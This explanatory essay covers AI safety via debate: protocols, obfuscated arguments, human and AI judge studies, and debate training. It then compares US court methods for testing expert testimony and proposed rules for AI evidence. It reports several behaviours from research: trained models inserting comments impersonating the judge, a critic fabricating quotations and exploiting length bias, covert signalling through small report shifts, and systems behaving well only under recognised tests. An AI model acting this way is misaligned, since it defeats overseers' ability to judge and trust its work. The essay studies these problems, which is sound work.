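The hospital's AI has no reason to mention the doctor's note it copied or the antibiotic it left out, and the pharmacists may not think to look for either. A second AI might point them out. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who decides which is right. Developers can accept the winning answer or train the AIs by rewarding whichever one wins.

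Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AIs whose work people can't evaluate directly. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one row

Suppose a hospital has a table of 2^20 (about a million) rows, each recording how many milligrams of a drug one patient received on one day. One AI, Alice, says the rows add up to 304,000,060, and another, Bob, says they add up to 304,000,000. The judge is a pharmacist who can't add up a million numbers.

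The pharmacist asks Alice for the totals of the top and bottom halves of the table. These must add up to Alice's figure, so if that figure is false, at least one of the half totals is false too. Bob has added up the rows and points to a false half. Alice then has to split that half, Bob points to a false quarter, and so on. After 20 splits, only one row remains. Alice says that it contains 300 milligrams, Bob says 240, and the pharmacist reads the row to see who is right.

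She has checked 20 additions and read one row. If Alice had falsified a single row, checking 20 rows at random would have had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. An honest Alice is safe, because all her subtotals are right and any row Bob chooses will match. The procedure doesn't need the polynomials that sum-check relies on, so a row could also hold something only a person can decide, such as a physician's judgement of one patient.

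Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs also cover, even if the judge has only modest computing power. For example, the judge can find out whether the first player can force a win in a long game by having Alice play first against Bob and seeing who wins. Alice can win whatever Bob does if a forced win exists, and Bob can stop her if it doesn't.

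The proof assumes that both debaters can play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that one debater argues for the truth. Developers try to make Bob an honest opponent by rewarding him when Alice loses. But if Alice's total is false and Bob has made the same mistake, nobody will point to the false half.

### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In their main technique, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other names one step that it says is wrong. For a computation of about a million simple logical operations, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the disputed operation, and the other three give its two inputs and its output.

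This provably works for every problem that an efficient debate can settle. The number of bits the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a small fixed number. No debate can do much better. For example, if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read about 20 bits.

Because the judge reads only 23 bits, misreading one may lead to the wrong verdict. A dishonest Alice can put her false step where the judge is most likely to misread it.

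### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could find the false half of the table because he could add up any part of it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They discovered these *obfuscated arguments* while testing debate with human debaters and judges, and had not managed to fix the problem, though they had fixed several others.

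Suppose N is the product of two secret primes with 1,000 digits each. Bob knows from a quick test that N is not prime, but neither he nor Alice can find its factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into a million ranges, claims that each range contains no factor, and offers to divide any range further until the judge can check what remains. Exactly one of the million claims is false. Bob knows this, but to pick the false claim at every split, he would have to factor N. If he guesses, he will almost certainly choose a true claim and lose.

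In this example, Bob could show the judge his quick test instead. He may have no such test in a dispute about a drug or a research plan. The judge can't take his word that Alice's argument must have a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long and correct argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the problem is hard to avoid. An AI can sometimes reach its answer by a short line of reasoning that people can't judge, while the version people could judge has more steps than even the AI could write out. The debaters then have to get to one step of the long version without seeing all of it.

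### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a protocol in which Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each part is true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then chooses a part where she thinks his estimate is badly wrong, and the debate continues on that part. Bob does well if his estimates are well calibrated.

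In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range has a one in a million chance of containing a factor. Over a million ranges, these chances add up to one expected factor, which fits his view that N is not prime. Alice can't exploit his estimates, because she doesn't know which range contains the factor either. But the outcome depends on the difference between a one in a million chance and no chance, which no judge could detect. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of their parts change slightly.

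Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play the two roles. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave the judge no useful information, rather than learning to argue honestly. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find the honest strategy even when the rules favour it. They don't think the models' size is the main cause, but a model this small is a weak test, since before training it sometimes failed even to state a valid probability.

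*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. When Alice divides a claim into parts, Bob can either dispute one part or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If his objection is right, she loses.

Their example is a claim that everyone agrees to accept if a majority of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so at least a sixth of all the papers are false entries on her list. These make up at least a quarter of the list, so a random pick by Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one. If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false entry could change the result. Bob can then win by pointing out how sensitive her argument is to a single error.

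The protocol measures sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority. At each split, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false part. If the debate goes down five levels, his chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repeated debates would catch Alice with 99% probability. That is far less work than checking every claim at the bottom, since five levels of splitting into 99 parts produce about 9.5 billion of them, but 4,700 human verdicts on one question would still be a lot of work.

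Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. The 2025 protocol's guarantee held only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions and taking their answers as given. To do substantially better, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

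A contract that is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its passages are acceptable has a ρ of 1,000, so under this protocol Alice could lose the debate even if the contract were perfect. Ordinary debate works well for the contract as long as Bob can find the bad passage, because he only has to point to it. The new protocols are for the case where he can't find it, but they don't help with claims that a single counterexample would refute.

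### Steering a judge with accurate statements

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in other ways. Suppose Alice argues correctly for a dose of 240 milligrams. If she has many true arguments to choose from, she could pick those that also make one manufacturer's product look good. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this freedom to choose among true arguments in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

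In one protocol, Alice reports a long series of probabilities and Bob can object to any that is too far off. The protocol has to tolerate small errors, because nobody can estimate probabilities exactly. Alice can therefore shift her reports slightly without losing, and use the direction of each shift to convey something about a matter outside the debate. Each report conveys very little, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

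Holland and colleagues measure how much information the judge receives about the other matter, but don't test whether it changes anyone's mind. They suggest letting Bob also object to errors that persist over several recent rounds. This restricts Alice more but gives the judge more work.

### Early experiments and the hidden text

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. The researchers usually assign the answer, so the AI defends a false one half the time.

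Between 2022 and 2024, researchers mainly used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. In the first tests, one or two turns of debate did not help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges answered more accurately with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the same arrangement with AI debaters, who had read a science-fiction story that the judge hadn't. More persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers, and human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to win such debates raised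 the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

In a hidden-text experiment, a debater can often settle the question by quoting the right sentence, which tells the judge something she had no other way to find out. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates without a hidden text, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. The hospital pharmacists are in a similar position to those judges when they have all 200 records but can't analyse them.

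### People as judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text on 507 people, divided among five conditions. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

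People chose between two statements before and after the debate, and the share who chose the true one rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance, but people became more confident.

This is the best recent evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but the final score of 57.6% is not high when guessing would get 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, too few to show that the score was better than chance. The debate group also started further behind, so the final scores for debate and consultancy are only about nine points apart, a gap that chance could produce in groups of this size.

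Combining people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues pooled answers into group votes that gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another made no further difference. Confidence was also a useful signal after a debate, since people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

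### Rhetoric

An honest debater has an advantage only if the judge responds to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Neither could invent facts. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use one of four rhetorical tricks: needless length, professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early framing that later arguments repeatedly returned to.

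On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The side accusing the culprit used the trick in half of the rewritten debates and the other side used it in the other half, so better evidence doesn't explain the result. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but the study had too few people to confirm any of them separately.

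Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect than those in the debates they kept. But training debaters also selects for whatever sways the judge. An honest debater could use the same tricks, and the outcome might then depend on which debater uses them better.

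### AI models as judges

Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so the judge will usually be another AI. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, with mixed results.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
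| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only two of the AI judges changed by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.2 improved, and Gemma, a very small model, got much worse. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. When the researchers told half of the judges to hold a false belief, accuracy before the debate fell to around 50%. Debate then raised it to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for the other three large models.

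Adding judges didn't solve this. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion did help panels of seven judges from several models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weaker AI judge. A strong model proposed and defended a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison case, the judge heard only the defence. No model had to argue for a position it didn't hold, which makes this a fairer comparison than a consultancy in which the AI must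 often defend a false answer.

The study scored judges from 0 to 100 on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions. The critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of these gained only 7 points with a simpler prompt. For the other two pairs, the critic made no detectable difference. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, so soundness improved and completeness barely changed.

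In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good. Judges in those two pairs also checked solutions much less after receiving a critique, and tended to summarize the objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In a post about the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they add a mathematics test and instead describe the condition for success as a minimum level of ability for the judge. With so few pairs, it is hard to tell which description fits better.

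Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A single independent critique is therefore an alternative to a full debate that takes less computation. But developers need the judge because the critic may be dishonest; if they could trust the critic, they could let it decide. No critic in this study had instructions to mislead.

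### Rewarding the winner

Irving, Christiano and Amodei meant debate mainly as a training method. A model in training may learn to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors, known as *judge hacking*. A critic with an incentive to expose those tricks might prevent this.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind with hard competition-style mathematics problems. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution, and Bob, the same model, criticized it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

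Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or Bob. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than accuracy not falling afterwards. Developers without the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training then. However, debate training used a learning rate four times lower, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

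Bob also hacked the judge. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this by penalizing critiques above a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some such way. But a short limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

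Even with the limit, the rewards shaped Bob's behavior more than his instructions did. The standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he won only when Alice lost, and late in training he rarely conceded. His objections were often fair, since Alice did skip steps, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solutions and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge.

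In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for the truth. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but he improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict. A debater can know the truth and still struggle to win with it, which is a difficulty for debate because the method relies on the truth being easier to defend.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that study could already solve most of the easier problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much it could reason. The studies differed in several other ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Their results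 also conflict less than they seem to, because the DeepMind critic behaved in much the same way until the researchers limited how long its responses could be.

Lechner and colleagues show mathematically how much harm a judge's errors could do in training. In ordinary training, a good learner that receives k wrong labels makes roughly k extra mistakes. For debate, they construct problems that the debaters could learn with d mistakes if the judge were perfect, but where k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. They also construct a problem that opposing debaters can't learn at all, although cooperating ones could learn it after a few mistakes. These are worst cases, and debaters may do much better on practical problems.

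Mathematics is also a favourable subject for such experiments because each problem has one right answer and a judge can often check the steps. A critic that wins nearly every debate is easy to notice on any subject, but without the right answers it would be hard to notice one that wins slightly too often. Developers won't have those answers for the tasks where they most need debate.

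## How do courts test experts whose reasoning they cannot follow?

Judges and juries have long had the same job as the weaker judge in an AI debate. When two specialists disagree about what caused a cancer or whose fingerprint was on a knife, people without scientific training have to decide the case. Courts also seldom have a way to check whether they decided correctly, although DNA tests on old evidence have provided one for several hundred convictions.

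Two checkers assess expert testimony in US federal courts. The judge decides whether it is admissible, meaning the jury may hear it, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it.

### The rules on expert testimony

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court in Washington refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Most American courts came to use this test. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes it as essentially counting how many experts in the relevant field accept a method, which a judge can do without understanding the science. But somebody has to decide which field is relevant, and if it consists of professional hair examiners, hair comparison will always pass. The test also rejects sound methods that are too new to be widely accepted.

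The Supreme Court dropped general acceptance as the deciding test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Families had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, claiming that it caused birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. The Court found no general-acceptance requirement in Rule 702, the federal rule on expert witnesses, and told trial judges to decide for themselves whether testimony is reliable. It suggested five things to consider:

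- whether anyone can test the method, or has tested it
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control how experts apply it
- how widely scientists accept it

Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that this would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

When the case went back to the appeals court, the court excluded the families' experts again. They had done their research for the lawsuit, nobody had peer reviewed it, and they had not explained their method. The court complained that it had "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". It had more confidence in research done independently of a lawsuit, because such research has to satisfy funders and institutions with no stake in the verdict.

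In the U.S. Supreme Court's *GE v Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed his exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited four studies of workers. Two stopped short of linking lung cancer to PCBs, the third was about a particular mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had also been exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's "ipse dixit" (Latin for "he himself said it"). There may be "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, in words quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*.

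*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience rather than science. A tire had come apart on a minivan, and a tire expert blamed a defect. His rule was that a failed tire must have been defective unless it showed at least two of four signs of misuse. This tire was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures, but he decided by sight and touch that the signs were too weak to count. The Court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony, noting that the record contained no evidence that other experts used his two-sign rule.

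Some judges still admitted doubtful opinions and left the jury to sort them out. A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 therefore states that the side offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The expert must have enough facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably. According to the National Academies, the amendment also makes clear that judges should stop experts from overstating their conclusions.

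### What does the judge have to understand?

These tests require very different amounts of knowledge from a judge. An error rate measures a method's results, so a judge can use it without knowing how the method works. If examiners compared 1,000 pairs of fingerprints from different people and wrongly declared ten matches, the judge can understand that number. But she needs to ask whether those prints were as smudged as the one in her case. She also needs to know whether the expert followed the procedure that researchers tested, which is why standards matter.

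Peer review and general acceptance show what other experts think of a method, which helps a court only if those experts could have noticed a mistake. Peer reviewers usually see a paper but not its raw data, so they would probably miss invented patient records.

A judge may also test the reasoning itself by asking whether the expert has stretched the evidence too far or ignored an obvious alternative explanation. The National Academies take these two questions from a 2022 court ruling. *Joiner* was a fairly easy case, because anyone could read that the researchers had not drawn the same conclusion from their studies as the experts did. It would be much harder to question the hospital AI's theory about liver enzymes. A judge could ask whether another drug might explain the patients' low clearance, but if the expert replied that he had adjusted for other drugs, she would have to understand the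 adjustment to know whether it worked.

### Brewer's argument

In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), the legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued that a judge or juror who can't follow the science has no rational way to choose between qualified experts who disagree. He found problems with four methods they might use. They lack the training to assess the science directly. Looking for contradictions may not help, because both experts may be consistent. Demeanor is a poor guide because lawyers coach witnesses to appear confident. Comparing credentials may not help either, since both experts may have good ones and it takes some expertise to know which credentials matter.

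Brewer thought that a choice made on such grounds is arbitrary even when it happens to be right, and that people in court deserve a decision that is not arbitrary. He proposed that whoever has the legal authority to decide should also have enough scientific training to understand the dispute.

Alvin Goldman answered that novices have other evidence, above all an expert's track record. Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller had already argued in 1993 that experts should teach jurors enough to judge the matter themselves, and that courts should not ask jurors to defer to experts. This is attractive when jurors can learn the subject in an afternoon, but some subjects, such as epidemiology, take much longer.

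Rule 702 also puts the burden of proof on the side offering expert testimony, so a judge who can't tell whether the testimony is reliable must exclude it. The rule isn't arbitrary, because it is known in advance and applies to everyone. It protects soundness but sacrifices completeness, so some people with real injuries will lose their cases because the judge could not follow an expert who was right.

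Brewer's argument is strongest for disputes about reasoning and weaker where someone has measured how often a method is right. In those cases, a judge needs to understand how to test a method fairly. That is still a technical skill, but she can use it for fingerprints, blood tests and tires.

### Do judges and jurors notice bad science?

Shortly after *Daubert*, many judges could not clearly explain some of the factors it gave them for screening scientific evidence. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges, most of whom supported such screening by judges. Asked to explain the factors, 82% showed a clear understanding of general acceptance and 71% of peer review, but only about 6% did so for falsifiability (whether a test could prove a theory wrong) and 4% for error rates. The two factors they explained best both rely on other people's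 opinions. Some judges may have understood more than they could explain in an interview.

In an experiment published in 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges a description of an expert's study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Neither the flaws nor peer review made a detectable difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence.

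Jurors did only slightly better. In a 2009 experiment, McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nuñez had 248 people eligible for jury service read about a trial in which an expert described his own study. They rated the study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when another factor could explain the result or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced it.

The Supreme Court wrote in *Daubert* that vigorous cross-examination and contrary evidence were the traditional ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert presented either good or flawed research. Some also read a prosecution expert's reply, which in one version explained what was wrong with the research. Jurors who read a reply were more sceptical of the defence expert, whether the research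 was good or bad, and returned more guilty verdicts. In the terms used for AI explanations, soundness improved but completeness got worse, and jurors became no better at telling good research from bad.

This result is more pessimistic than those of some AI debate experiments, though the jurors read a single reply in a transcript and could not ask questions. Cross-examination has done better in at least one study. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that it helped mock jurors notice a missing control group when the lawyer's questions were informed by the science, which required the lawyer to know about the flaw beforehand.

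### What experts said in court

In real trials, defence lawyers have often failed to challenge invalid expert testimony. *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (Garrett and Neufeld, 2009) examined 137 trial transcripts in which forensic analysts testified for the prosecution against people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 82 of them (60%), an analyst drew conclusions that misstated the scientific data or had no data behind them. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts with 52 different employers, so the problem wasn't limited to a few people. Defence lawyers rarely questioned the invalid claims and rarely had experts of their own.

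In most of these cases, neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer stopped an expert from making claims that the science didn't support. All the defendants had been wrongly convicted, so the 60% is not an estimate for trials in general, and it doesn't show that the invalid testimony caused each conviction.

Hair comparison was one of the most common methods in those trials. An examiner would compare a hair from the crime scene with one from the suspect under a microscope and judge whether they looked alike. In 2015 the FBI published the first results of a review of its examiners' testimony, conducted with the Justice Department and two defence organizations. Examiners had given evidence against a defendant in 268 trials, and their testimony contained erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the testimony contained errors in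 33 of those cases.

The errors were mostly overstatements. Some examiners claimed that a hair came from one particular person, which the method can't establish, and others gave probabilities that nobody had measured. Some told juries how many thousands of hairs they had compared and how rarely two people's hairs had looked the same. This experience didn't show that their matches were accurate, because nobody had told them which past matches were right, and without that feedback an examiner can grow more confident while repeating the same mistake for decades.

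DNA testing could have given hair examiners the feedback they lacked on whether their conclusions were right. In 2002 two FBI scientists published mitochondrial DNA results for hairs that examiners had compared under a microscope. Of 80 hairs that examiners had said were consistent with coming from a particular person, 9, or about 11%, came from somebody else. A jury would have learned more about the reliability of hair comparison from that figure than from an examiner's years of experience.

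### Samples with known answers

Researchers can measure an examiner's error rate by preparing pairs of samples themselves, so that they know which pairs match. These are called *black-box* studies because they record only the samples the examiner receives and the conclusions the examiner reaches, not the reasoning in between.

Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The non-matching pairs included lookalikes from a search of the FBI's fingerprint database, which made the test more realistic. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of different people's prints, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. If the claim to check is that two prints match, soundness against honest mistakes was very good and completeness was slightly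 worse. There were six false matches in all, and no two examiners made the same one, so a second examiner working independently would have caught them.

Independence is hard to achieve in practice. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI matched a print on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the FBI accepted that the print belonged to an Algerian man the Spanish police had identified.

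In a small experiment in 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints and told him it was the mistaken Mayfield match. The pair was actually one that the examiner had declared a match in a real case years earlier. Four of the five changed their minds. Planting a hint in an AI's prompt is the same kind of test, and neither the examiners nor the models could be relied on to report what had swayed them.

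In the September 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, President Obama's council of science advisers argued that when a method depends on an examiner's judgement, only black-box studies can establish that it is valid. The council said that experience, professional standards and agreement among examiners were no substitute. It found that fingerprint comparison had passed this test, though with a higher error rate than jurors might expect. Allowing for chance, the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 according to the FBI study, and 1 in 18 according to a study by a Florida police department. The council found that bite-mark comparison was far from passing. It found only one suitably designed study of matching bullets and cartridge cases to guns. The Justice Department said it would not adopt the council's recommendations on what evidence courts should admit.

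The error rate in the firearms study, from the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. Examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22 and called the other 735 inconclusive. The error rate is 1.0% of all comparisons, or 1.5% of those in which the examiner reached a conclusion. If "inconclusive" counts as a mistake, it is 35%. An examiner who knows he is being tested can lower his measured error rate by answering "inconclusive" for every hard pair, then give definite answers more readily in real cases. The crime laboratory in Houston deals with this by slipping made-up cases into its examiners' ordinary work.

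That precaution would matter even more with a deceptive explainer, which could behave well only when it recognized a test.

### Experts who work for the court

Each side in an American trial normally chooses and pays its own experts, and it can keep looking until it finds one who agrees with it. Federal judges can also appoint their own expert under Rule 706, but they rarely do. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, about one in five federal trial judges had appointed one, and more than half of those had done so only once. Many judges felt that the two sides should be responsible for the evidence.

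The best-known example is the litigation over silicone breast implants. In 1996 a federal judge, Sam Pointer, appointed four scientists from different fields to review the claim that implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not support the claim.

A neutral expert has less reason to mislead, but the judge still can't follow the reasoning. In the 1993 survey, judges said the outcome almost always agreed with what their appointed expert told them. In effect, the expert decided the case, and a mistake would have been hard for anyone to notice. In the Mayfield case, the court's expert was independent of the FBI but made the same error.

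Australian courts developed a different approach, known as concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The opposing experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. At the hearing they testify side by side. The judge takes them through the disagreements one at a time, and the experts can comment on each other's answers and question each other.

The joint statement can narrow a dispute, somewhat like the debate in which two AIs reduce a disagreement about a million rows to a single row. Suppose two pharmacologists disagree about the hospital's dose. They might find that they agree on the blood levels, the equation and the target, and disagree only about whether the antibiotic explains the low clearance. A judge can assess that question more easily than two conflicting reports. Each expert also has to make his claims to another expert, who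 would recognize a bluff.

Evaluations of joint questioning in Australia and England have mostly relied on the opinions of judges, lawyers and experts, most of whom liked it. It saves time, and experts say they can explain themselves better. Nobody has shown that it leads to more correct decisions, since that would require cases in which the right answer is known. It could also favour the more forceful speaker, and two experts with the same training may agree on something false.

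### A rule for machines

An AI's conclusions can also reach a jury without an expert. Suppose a patient harmed by the lower dose sues the hospital, and the hospital wants to show the jury the AI's analysis. If a pharmacologist relies on the analysis in her testimony, Rule 702 applies and the judge must examine whether the AI is reliable. But the hospital might call only the technician who typed in the question and printed the answer. Rule 702 may not cover him, because he gives no opinion of his own. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

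The committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence proposed a new Rule 707 to fill this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the text released for public comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements for facts, methods and their application if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence from a witness. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

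Critics objected to the proposed federal rule on AI evidence for different reasons. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, approved of the rule's aim but complained that "machine-generated" is so vague that it could cover any computer printout. It added that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with a speculative future problem. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). According to testimony in the U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), lawyers were unlikely ever to risk offering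 such evidence without an expert.

By contrast, Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Some feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is stronger. Courts can already admit this evidence without the rule's added requirement, so the rule is unlikely to let in more of it unless judges treat it as a seal of approval.

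On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule for now, but it revised the draft to refer to "artificial intelligence" and to require notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced that evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof.

The draft's explanatory note tells judges that, in most cases, they should find that an AI system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and pointing to validation studies with a low error rate. The committee therefore took much the same position as the President's science advisers had on fingerprint examiners, that measured results can stand in for an explanation. The note also tells judges to ask whether the validation cases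 resembled the one in court, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing side has access to it. These are good questions for an honest but fallible system, but they don't cover whether the system could recognize a validation test.

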